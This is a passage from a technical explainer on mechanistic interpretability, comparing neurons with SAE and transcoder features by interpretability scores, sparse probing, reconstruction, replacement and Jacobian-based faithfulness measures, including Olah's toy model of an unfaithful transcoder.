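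Ablating random subsets of the units outside the circuit would reveal such a pair, because the output would shift by 3 whenever only one of the two was ablated. A circuit found on one sentence type could also be tested on another, just as testing on sentences with two men or two women revealed the flaws in the pruned circuits. Both tests work for neurons and learned features, and a circuit that passes them may well need more than 200 units.

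## Whether a person can say what a unit does

A circuit of 200 units explains little until someone can say what each unit does. People usually find out by reading texts that activate the unit. But a model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a transcoder can have millions of features, too many for people to study one by one. Researchers therefore have language models write descriptions of the units, then test whether the descriptions can be used to predict when the units are active.

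### Testing a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method for neurons in 2023. An explainer model reads excerpts that activate a unit and writes a short description. A scorer model then gets the description and some new excerpts, and predicts how the unit responds to them. There are several versions of this last step:

- In simulation, the scorer estimates the unit's activation at every token, and the score reflects how well the estimates correlate with the real activations.
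- In detection, the scorer decides whether any token in the excerpt activates the unit.
- In fuzzing, the researchers highlight some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens that activate the unit.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. For each feature, the explainer read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, so the description had to cover weak activations as well as strong ones. For detection and fuzzing, the scorer then judged 50 excerpts that activated the feature and 50 that did not, so guessing would score about 50%.

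Describing units this way is fairly cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 to describe 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B and $45 to score the descriptions. At that rate, descriptions alone would cost about $8,500 for all the neurons of Llama 3 8B, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations, and almost $280,000 for the 30 million features of the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shabalin and Piotrowski credit Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) with extending automatic descriptions to catalogues of all the neurons in a model. Someone tracing a circuit can look up a neuron in such a catalogue instead of interpreting it from scratch.

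A clear unit can get a low score if the explainer describes it badly. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. A polysemantic neuron can also get a high score, because a description such as "legal text or places in Texas" could predict its activations very well.

These scores also cover only what activates a unit. In late layers, many features are easiest to label by the words they promote. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in the middle layers were harder to label, and used the texts that activate them, the words they promote and the other features they connect to.

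### Sorting excerpts without a description

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced two tests that don't require a written description. In one, the sort eval, a judge model is given excerpts that activate each of two units, then has to identify which unit a new excerpt activates.

In the other test, the contrastive eval, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers look for units that are active on just one of the sentences. The judge sees other texts that activate the unit and has to predict which of the two sentences activates it. They designed this test because features often activated on only some instances of a concept. A "flower" feature, for example, might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

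Anthropic chose its measures partly by checking that they improved as SAE training loss improved. This is reasonable for comparing one SAE with another, but neurons have no such loss, so the check doesn't show that the measures compare neurons and features fairly.

A sort eval measures whether a judge can tell two units apart, which can be easy even when a unit has a few meanings. Suppose a neuron has two equally common meanings, and the judge sees ten excerpts drawn at random from its activations. The chance that at least one shares the new excerpt's meaning is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. The judge will nearly always recognise the match, so the neuron will score almost as well as one with a single meaning.

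With 30 equally common meanings, the chance of a match falls to 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%. If the judge guesses whenever there is no match, its accuracy is about 64%. A unit with a high score is therefore unlikely to have dozens of unrelated meanings, but it could easily have two or three.

### The evidence for learned features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison by human readers in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They read texts that activated random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They also compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features. The features were again more interpretable on average, and they also scored higher for specificity in an automatic rating.

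*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended automatic descriptions to SAE features across several models. According to Paulo and colleagues, SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons, even when only the most active neurons in a layer were counted.

Their own experiments compared SAEs on MLP outputs with transcoders for the same MLPs. Most of the transcoders were skip transcoders, which apply a linear map to the MLP's input and add the result to the transcoder's output. The scores below are percentages for about 500 features from each dictionary, with 32 features active per token.

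| Model | Transcoder type | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Plain | 74.6 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 78.7 |
| Pythia 160M | Skip | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| Pythia 410M | Skip | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 |

The transcoders scored higher in every comparison, by 4 to 12 points. Descriptions of their features also lost less accuracy on weaker activations than descriptions of SAE features did. For skip transcoders, though, the scores cover only part of what replaces the MLP, because the linear map also contributes to the output and nobody has labelled it. Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

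Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to score cross-layer transcoder features, per-layer transcoder features and neurons on two measures. Cross-layer features scored highest, then per-layer features, and both scored substantially better than neurons. Cross-layer features scored better in larger dictionaries, but those dictionaries were also trained for longer.

As in their test of next-token predictions, the researchers set neuron activations below a threshold to zero. Raising the threshold made the remaining activations easier to interpret, until they scored about as well as the features of the smallest dictionaries. But a higher threshold also discards more of what the MLP computes, and at every threshold both kinds of transcoder balanced interpretability with the other measures better than neurons did. So even Anthropic's results suggest that the strongest neuron activations are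 fairly easy to interpret and that the weaker ones are harder.

### Strong activations and weak ones

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for neurons. The "key-value memories" are the MLP layers, in which each neuron detects a pattern (the key) and adds a fixed direction to the output (the value). Ye and colleagues treated thresholded neurons as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski take the results to show that neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks, which is a stronger claim than the title's "nearly as interpretable".

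Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested strong and weak activations separately, using sort evals on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with neurons split by sign. In each trial, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read ten excerpts for each of two units and decided which unit an eleventh belonged to. The researchers either took the ten excerpts that activated the unit most strongly, or sorted all the unit's recorded excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and took one at random from each.

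Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest excerpts, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' when the excerpts came from the whole range. This reconciles most of the earlier results. Studies that sample a neuron's activations broadly find it polysemantic, while those that use only its strongest activations find it nearly as clear as a learned feature.

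The tie between neurons and features is approximate. Each condition had 500 trials, so if the judge was right about 90% of the time, the standard error was about 1.3 percentage points. A difference of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. A language model also did all the judging, and Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic evaluation with people.

A neuron's strong activations can be easy to interpret. For example, one neuron in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B has an activation of 23 on "my apologies for taking a month", 17 on another text with "apology" and about 13 on "Never apologize". It also promotes words such as "apologize" and "apology" in the output, so the same label fits what activates it and what it does.

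A neuron's weaker activations also carry information. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and collected up to 4,096 of each one's strongest positive activations, far beyond the top ten. They grouped each neuron's activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons in the layer were active at the same time. Given example texts from two clusters of the same neuron, a judge model assigned a new text to the right cluster 93% of the time. The neurons therefore seem to have several recognisable meanings, which a neuron's activation alone doesn't separate.

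Other neurons can help to separate a polysemantic neuron's different meanings. In a harder version of the test, the judge saw only texts that strongly activated the four neurons, other than the one under study, most closely associated with each cluster. It saw no texts from the clusters, yet still chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person reading a neuron graph could use the same information by checking which other neurons are active at a token before deciding what a polysemantic neuron means there.

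### Finding a concept with a single unit

Sparse probing reverses the direction of all these tests, starting from a concept and searching for units that detect it. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected in 2025, covering subjects such as sentiment, programming code, toxicity and facts. For each task, they picked the unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a simple classifier on that unit's activation alone.

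Accuracy here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Gemma 3 4B, the average was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for the transcoder. Neurons were level or ahead on all eight models compared, with leads from 0.011 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 on Gemma 2 2B.

Another analysis of Gemma 3 4B split neurons by sign and scored each task at its best layer. Neurons scored higher, 0.877 to 0.849, doing clearly better on 70 tasks and clearly worse on 18. The researchers chose the best layer using the test data, which probably raised both scores slightly.

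These results are strong evidence that single neurons carry information about many concepts, but much weaker evidence that the neurons represent those concepts, because a classifier needs only a correlation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 30 on texts about pensions, 3 on "social security", 1 on "national security" and 0.5 on "social media". If the task is to recognise "social security" and the test set has no texts about pensions, any cut-off between 1 and 3 separates the examples perfectly, so the AUC is perfect. But "social security" would be a poor label for this neuron, because it responds ten times as strongly to texts about pensions.

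AUC can also favour units that are always slightly active. A feature that is active on 40% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones can't rank the other 60% of positive examples above the negative ones, so its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A neuron whose activation varies on every text and averages 1.5 standard deviations higher on positive examples has an AUC of about 0.86 if its activations follow a normal distribution, even though many negative examples activate it more than many positive ones do. This may account for part of the neurons' lead, because transcoder features are exactly zero on most tokens and neurons almost never are.

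### Word pairs

Transcoders consistently beat neurons only on the tasks that required recognising a particular two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from 1,500 such phrases whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict. For each phrase, half of the examples contained it and the rest contained only one of its words, so a unit that responded to "security" in general would fail on "social security".

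They searched the first six layers for the best single unit for each phrase. Then they found the text that activated that unit most strongly in a large sample of web pages and checked whether it contained the phrase, a step that probing normally leaves out.

| Model | Units | AUC with one unit, first layer | Strongest text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.891 | 0.0% |
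| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.946 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.992 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons in routed experts | 0.902 | 20.1% |

The AUCs of neurons and transcoder features are fairly close, and with eight units per phrase in the first layer of Gemma 3 4B they are almost equal, at 0.991 and 0.996. The difference is much larger in the last column, where almost none of the chosen neurons responded most strongly to the phrase they were supposed to detect, while three-quarters of Gemma's transcoder features did.

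The check is strict, since a unit that responds reliably to a phrase could still fail by responding more strongly to something else. But it rules out accidental successes like the one in the pension example.

The transcoder's advantage also depends on how it was trained. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained to reconstruct the MLP output from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. An ordinary transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC, but only 2.6% of its chosen features passed the check. The ordinary transcoder would have been little better than neurons for finding units with phrase-level meanings.

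Gemma 4 26B divides most of its MLP neurons among 128 "experts" per layer and runs only eight experts on each token. The experts have about 90,000 neurons per layer in total, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 4 26B's higher score suggests that neurons can represent narrower concepts when there are more of them, though Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary.

### Three neurons for "red"

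The three layer-22 neurons that Gemma 3 4B activates on the Russian word for "red" show how a transcoder can make a polysemantic group of neurons easier to read:

- Neuron 5039, with an activation of 5.31, responds to "red" and "transparent", and also to words such as "display", "visible" and "appear".
- Neuron 7405, with an activation of 8.00, responds to many colour words and to the word "color" itself.
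- Neuron 10102, with an activation of 1.40, responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy", which look and sound alike.

Red is the obvious thing they have in common. Ablation experiments and the graph's edges both indicate that the first two together help the model predict "red".

A unit that combines neurons can respond to this overlap. Suppose it adds the activations of neurons 5039 and 7405 and switches on only when the total exceeds 10. If "transparent" gives 5 and 0, "blue" gives 0 and 8, and "red" gives 5 and 8, the unit switches on only for "red", whose total is 13. A real transcoder feature takes the MLP's input instead of the neurons' activations, but it can respond to the same overlap.

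Shabalin and Piotrowski found two features of roughly this kind in one of their own transcoders. They approximated each feature's output direction as a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions:

| Feature | Neuron 5039 | Neuron 7405 | Other neurons | Cosine similarity with 5039 alone | Cosine similarity with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28197 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 and 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
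| 29081 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.21 and 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the directions were identical. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the feature's squared length that the neurons account for. This share is 72% for the first feature and 61% for the second, so a substantial part of each feature comes from elsewhere.

Both features have all their strongest activations on the word "red". Both are active on this prompt, so the transcoder has split the concept between them instead of giving it one unit. Other features in the transcoder correspond to different meanings of neuron 5039, including one for transparency in the sense of openness and fairness.

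Google's Gemma Scope transcoder was less helpful, contributing only close counterparts of the three neurons to the pruned graph. Some were more specific to "red" than the neurons were, but the counterpart of neuron 5039 still responded to both "red" and "transparent".

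## Whether the units match what the model computes

The transcoder features for "red" are easier to interpret than the three neurons they combine, but Gemma 3 4B may not use anything like them, so researchers have to check how closely the transcoder imitates the MLP. They can compare its outputs with the MLP's, replace the MLP with it and see how the model's predictions change, or change the input and compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond.

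### Reconstruction, replacement and mechanistic faithfulness

Reconstruction is the match between the transcoder's output m̂ and the MLP's output m at one layer. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = ( average of ‖m − m̂‖² ) / ( average of ‖m − m̄‖² ),

where m̄ is the average MLP output. A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0. A transcoder with an FVU of 1 does no better than predicting m̄ for every token.

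Replacement concerns the whole model. Researchers substitute transcoders for the MLPs, run the model and compare its next-token predictions with the original's. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both models give the highest probability to the same token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q),

where p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the replacement's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the original gives "Austin" 70% and "Dallas" 30%. A replacement that gives them 60% and 40% has a KL divergence of 0.02, and one that gives them 51% and 49% has a divergence of 0.07. Both replacements agree with the original on the top token.

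Units can reconstruct the MLP output well but replace it poorly, or the reverse, as Shabalin and Piotrowski stress, because later layers depend on some directions in that output more than others. A large error in a direction that no later component uses raises the FVU without changing the predictions, while even a small error in the direction that separates "Austin" from "Dallas" may change the answer.

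Mechanistic faithfulness, or agreement in the steps of the computation, depends on how both models respond to a change. For very small changes to an MLP's input, the response depends only on the layer's Jacobian, a matrix J whose entry J_ij is the slope of output i with respect to input j. In Gemma 3 4B, where the MLP reads and writes 2,560 numbers, this matrix has about 6.6 million entries. Jacobian alignment is the cosine between the MLP's matrix A and the transcoder's matrix B:

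alignment = Σ A_ij B_ij / √( Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij² ).

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two matrices are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. It ignores overall size, so a transcoder whose responses are all half as strong as they should be still scores 1.

### A transcoder with the right outputs and the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, describes a transcoder whose units don't match what the model computes. The model it imitates takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and each output depends on only one input.

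A version with three inputs shows the problem. Suppose the training data contains inputs with one positive number and two zeros, and also many copies of the input (1, 1, 1). Consider a transcoder with four features:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which writes to the first output
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which writes to the second
- ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which writes to the third
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes equally to all three.

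| Input | In the training data? | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | Yes | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | No | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder makes no errors on the training data, so its FVU there is 0. If the layer were part of a language model, later layers would receive the same vectors as before, and the KL divergence would be 0 too. But lowering the first input from 1 to 0.5 changes all three of the transcoder's outputs and only one of the model's. At (1, 1, 1), the model's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. The alignment between the two Jacobians is 3 / (√3 × 3), or 0.58.

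The sparsity penalty favours this mistake because a faithful transcoder needs three active features on (1, 1, 1), while the unfaithful one needs only the last feature. That feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, has in effect memorised the input. In his experiment, the ordinary inputs were random numbers between −1 and 1, with many set to zero. Without repeated inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly the two ReLU features per number. When one repeated input made up 5% of the data, a datapoint feature appeared, and the ordinary features shifted so that they stayed off on that input. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made such features more likely.

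Large text collections also contain repeated passages, so transcoders for language models might learn datapoint features. Olah didn't test that, and he asks readers to treat all his results with low confidence. A datapoint feature is correct, though, if the language model has memorised the same passage.

Olah removed the datapoint feature by adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing both matrices in full would take a great deal of compute, so he multiplied each by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average. The other features remained slightly distorted. He also warns that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but very negative biases, which would have steep slopes but contribute almost nothing to the output.

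A transcoder must reproduce the MLP output at every layer, which limits how far its steps can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Two of them can produce the same result in different ways, but they would probably have to be the same algorithm if their memory matched after every operation. Cross-layer transcoders can differ more from the model because their features write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) reports that, in a toy model, a cross-layer transcoder can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits.

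### Comparing SAEs with transcoders

Olah considers SAEs' mistakes less serious than transcoders', because SAEs don't model the computation. An awkward set of features may make the computation hard to understand, but it still describes the contents of the activation vector correctly as long as each feature has one meaning and together they explain the vector. When researchers switched to transcoders, they began to model the computation itself, and Olah writes that he underappreciated how radical this change was.

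Switching from SAEs to transcoders doesn't seem to have made reconstruction worse. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

*DifFRACT* compares SAEs and transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes text and image information in separate streams. For each stream at three depths, the researchers trained both types with the same architecture and training setup. Both had to produce the MLP's output, but the SAEs received that output as their input, while the transcoders received the MLP's input. In all six cases, the transcoders had similar or slightly lower error for the same number of active features. This is a good result for transcoders, because they had to predict a vector that the SAEs were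 given. But the paper measures "faithfulness" here by reconstruction error, so the comparison can't show whether the transcoders compute the output in the same way as the MLP.

### Anthropic's replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues measured all three kinds of agreement on their 18-layer test model. The largest CLT they trained for it has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. This CLT reproduced the original model's top prediction on only about 50% of the test prompts, even though its normalised reconstruction error seems low, at about 11.5%.

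One reason is that errors in early layers cause later features to receive activations unlike those in the CLT's training data, which came only from the original model. The researchers also kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to avoid uninteresting tokens. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, where many tokens are easier.

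Per-layer transcoders matched the model's top token less often than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with the same total number of features. This comparison favours CLTs, which have many more decoder weights per feature. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others.

The thresholded neurons did worse than either kind of transcoder, but they may have been at a disadvantage because all layers shared a single cut-off. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3, the activation a neuron needs to rank among the strongest in its layer grows about tenfold from early to late layers. They attribute this to the growth of the residual stream, which Ameisen and colleagues also observed in their 18-layer model. A cut-off that suits the late layers would remove nearly all the neurons from the early ones. Keeping a fixed number of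 neurons per layer avoids this problem.

### How much of a graph the features account for

Ameisen and colleagues judge an attribution graph by how much of its influence comes from error nodes, which they measure with two scores. Top-1 agreement wouldn't work because the local replacement model always matches the original model on the prompt it was built for.

The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes with more influence.

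Suppose a graph is a single chain in which the output gets 90% of its input from feature X, X gets 80% from feature Y, and Y gets 50% from a token. Error nodes supply the rest at each step. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The completeness score is about 0.76, because most of the input to the important nodes comes from features or the token, even though most of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes.

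On one prompt, about interviews with a patent examiner, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a replacement score of 0.61 and per-layer transcoders had 0.37. Their completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78. Across the evaluation prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs was the biggest improvement in method, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

A high replacement score can come from short paths as well as from small errors. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. CLTs are designed to shorten paths, so their higher scores don't show that they follow the model's steps more closely. If the model takes four steps, a two-step graph could score higher than a four-step graph and be less faithful.

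### What happened when Anthropic perturbed the model

Ameisen and colleagues first tested the faithfulness of their graphs by checking whether the graphs could predict the effects of ablations. They ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation.

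The researchers also compared the graph's influence between pairs of features with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one, and found a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.72. Because the graph's influence scores have no sign, they used only the size of each effect. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the graph correctly identifies which features excite others and which suppress them.

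A broader test also compared the local replacement model with the original. The researchers froze attention, made the same change to both models at one token, and recorded how the activations shifted at each later layer. Some changes altered an earlier feature, and others added a feature's encoder direction or a random direction to the residual stream.

One layer after the change, the shifts in the original and replacement models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent if the squared error is divided by the squared length of the original model's shift, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would then have an error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. On that scale, a replacement model that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1.

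The agreement got much worse over the following layers. The directions of the shifts diverged gradually, but their sizes sometimes became very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes differ because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation denominators fixed, so nothing shrinks a vector that has grown too large.

In a real language model, larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better but didn't respond with greater mechanistic faithfulness. Their shifts were slightly less accurate in direction and considerably less accurate in size. The tests don't show whether datapoint features contributed to this.

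Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest of them the errors then grew slightly faster than in cross-layer transcoders. The tests therefore give no clear reason to prefer either kind. Ameisen and colleagues report no such results for neurons.

### Pruned neurons with a trained correction

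Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the neuron baseline again on several open models. They split each neuron by sign and kept only the strongest activations in each layer. On Gemma 3 4B, these raw neurons did badly, as Anthropic's had. The KL divergence was high, and the FVU was above 1, which means that predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

They think the FVU is so high because Gemma 3 normalises the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. Pruning usually makes this output shorter, and normalisation stretches it again, including any part that points the wrong way. If the stretched vector has the right length but a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the correct one, its squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 times the squared length of the correct vector.

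The researchers then trained a correction for each layer. If y is the output of the remaining neurons, the corrected output is

ŷ = W_recon y + b.

W_recon starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and training reduces both the FVU and the KL divergence. For Gemma 3 4B, W_recon has about 6.6 million weights per layer. A transcoder with 262,144 features has about 1.3 billion, roughly 200 times as many.

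With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, though the FVU was still substantially higher than theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same result across the models they tested. Adding a trained linear map from the layer's input, and then an extra trained term for each active neuron, improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

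The comparison of KL divergences is uneven because the researchers trained the neuron correction to reduce KL directly. Transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs, and the paper doesn't describe giving them the same extra training. A similar correction might lower their KL divergence too. The experiment still shows that a model can run well on few neurons per layer with a fairly small correction, which had seemed unlikely from Anthropic's baseline.

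Shabalin and Piotrowski computed Anthropic's replacement score for 30 prompts on graphs with different numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 units per token, the practical range for circuit tracing, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons. The researchers' own TopK transcoders did not, so the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. The researchers count this score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name, because it depends on how much of each MLP output ends up in error nodes.

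### Whether corrected neurons are still the model's own

The correction does not change a neuron's activation on a given input. But it changes the neuron's output direction from d_i to W_recon d_i, so training now partly determines the neuron's effect on later layers.

This can assign one neuron's effect to another. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to a later unit and neuron B adds 1, and the two are nearly always active together. If pruning removes B, training may adjust W_recon so that A's output adds 3. The total is right on most texts, but on a text that activates only A, the corrected model adds 3 instead of 2. Even when both are active, the graph attributes B's effect to A. Corrected neurons therefore have the model's own inputs but partly learned outputs. The additional map from the layer's input is a further departure from the original model, because its contribution doesn't belong to any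 neuron.

Circuit tracers don't need the correction if they keep all the neurons, because the terms h_i d_i then add up to the exact MLP output on every input, including perturbed ones. The FVU and KL divergence are therefore 0, and the Jacobian alignment and replacement score are 1.

But exactness alone doesn't make neurons good units. The 4,096 coordinates of an MLP output in Llama 3 8B also add up exactly, and so does a whole MLP treated as one unit. The neuron graphs that people read are also approximate, because they leave out most neurons and RelP computes their edges in a linearised copy of the model. With neurons, a researcher can check these approximations by restoring any missing neuron and seeing what changes.

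### Comparing the Jacobians

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured the Jacobian alignment of pruned neurons and transcoders, this time without a trained correction. The MLP's Jacobian is

J_MLP = W_down [ diag( σ′(g) ⊙ u ) W_gate + diag( σ(g) ) W_up ],

where g and u are the lists of gate and up values, and diag puts a list on the diagonal of a matrix. For pruned neurons, the researchers used the same formula but set the entries of the dropped neurons to zero. A transcoder's Jacobian is simpler. Each active feature contributes the product of its decoder and encoder vectors:

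J_TC = Σ dec_f enc_fᵀ, summed over the active features f.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment with the MLP was about 0.3, and nearly all of it came from features that closely match single neurons. At that alignment, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the same number of neurons.

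No transcoder with so few active features could score 1, because its Jacobian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active feature. The researchers calculated the highest possible score from the largest singular values of the MLP's Jacobian, which measure its strongest responses. Pruned neurons achieved most of this maximum score.

Neurons have an advantage in this test because their Jacobian consists of terms from the matrix it has to match. Olah also gives a reason not to aim for a perfect match. If a model spreads a concept over ten neurons that each help represent other concepts, he expects one large singular value for the active concept and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that captured only the large one would have a lower alignment but might describe the computation better. Some of the transcoders' shortfall may therefore be harmless, though the limit Shabalin and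 Piotrowski calculated already leaves out the weakest responses.

The measure can also depend heavily on a few units. In many layers of Gemma 3, fewer than ten neurons or features lined up with the normalisation step's scaling weights and dominated the cosine. The scores became informative only after the researchers removed this scaling.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that Jacobians describe only very small changes and that they didn't test larger interventions. An ablation can push a feature below its threshold or change which neurons are among the strongest, and neither effect appears in the Jacobian. Repeating Anthropic's perturbation tests with pruned neurons would cover such cases. The strongest neurons would have to be selected again after each perturbation, because a previously weak neuron may become one of them.

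## Cross-layer transcoders: shorter graphs and skipped steps

A Jacobian test compares a transcoder with one MLP at a time, so it can't show whether a graph has the right steps from one layer to the next. This matters particularly for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write directly to the MLP outputs of every later layer. Anthropic's researchers chose this design because it makes graphs shorter and easier to read, but a shorter graph may leave out something the model computes along the way.

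### Repeating a feature or computing a new one

Suppose the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7 each read "Dallas" and add 1 along the direction for Texas. None depends on the others, so together they act like a single wide MLP that adds 3. One CLT feature that reads at layer 5 and writes to all three layers describes this superposition across layers well.

Now suppose layer 5 reads "Dallas" and adds a Texas direction, and layer 7 reads that direction and adds one for Austin. This is a multi-step circuit, because layer 7 transforms what layer 5 computed. A single CLT feature could read "Dallas" at layer 5 and write the Texas direction to layer 5's MLP output and the Austin direction to layer 7's. It would reproduce both outputs correctly, but the graph would not show that the model used Texas to get Austin.

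Lange and colleagues (2026) suggest two ways to tell superposition across layers from a multi-step circuit. One is to compare the directions that the layers write. If they are roughly perpendicular, the later layer is computing something new. The other is to remove layer 5's contribution from layer 7's input. In superposition across layers, layer 7 still adds its part, but in the multi-step circuit it stops adding Austin.

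The two tests can disagree when a later layer amplifies what an earlier one wrote. The residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, and normalisation divides it by its length, so if the stream doubles in length, an earlier contribution counts for half as much. Ameisen and colleagues explain that later layers therefore have to keep adding to a piece of information so that it stays readable. The direction stays the same, which suggests a single feature, but the later layers depend on the earlier ones.

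### What merging repeated features gains

When several layers repeat or amplify a concept, per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for it at each of those layers, and all of these features appear in the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of length 7 made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1.

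They also measured the average length of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, giving more weight to paths with more influence. On a prompt about capitals, the average was 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in each case. The CLT also had shorter paths on average across their evaluation prompts.

Shorter paths are less likely to break. A CLT has to learn an amplified feature only once, while per-layer transcoders have to learn a copy of it at each layer in the chain. If they miss one copy, an error node takes its place and the trace ends there. If each feature in a chain of seven had a 95% chance of being in the dictionary, independently of the others, the whole chain would be complete only about 70% of the time.

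This also explains why CLTs can compete with per-layer transcoders when both use the same training compute. Each CLT feature has more decoder weights, but Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach the same performance.

But a short path is only an advantage if it is correct, and in the Copenhagen example it may not be. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

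### Why extra decoders are cheap

The loss that Ameisen and colleagues use to train a CLT has two parts:

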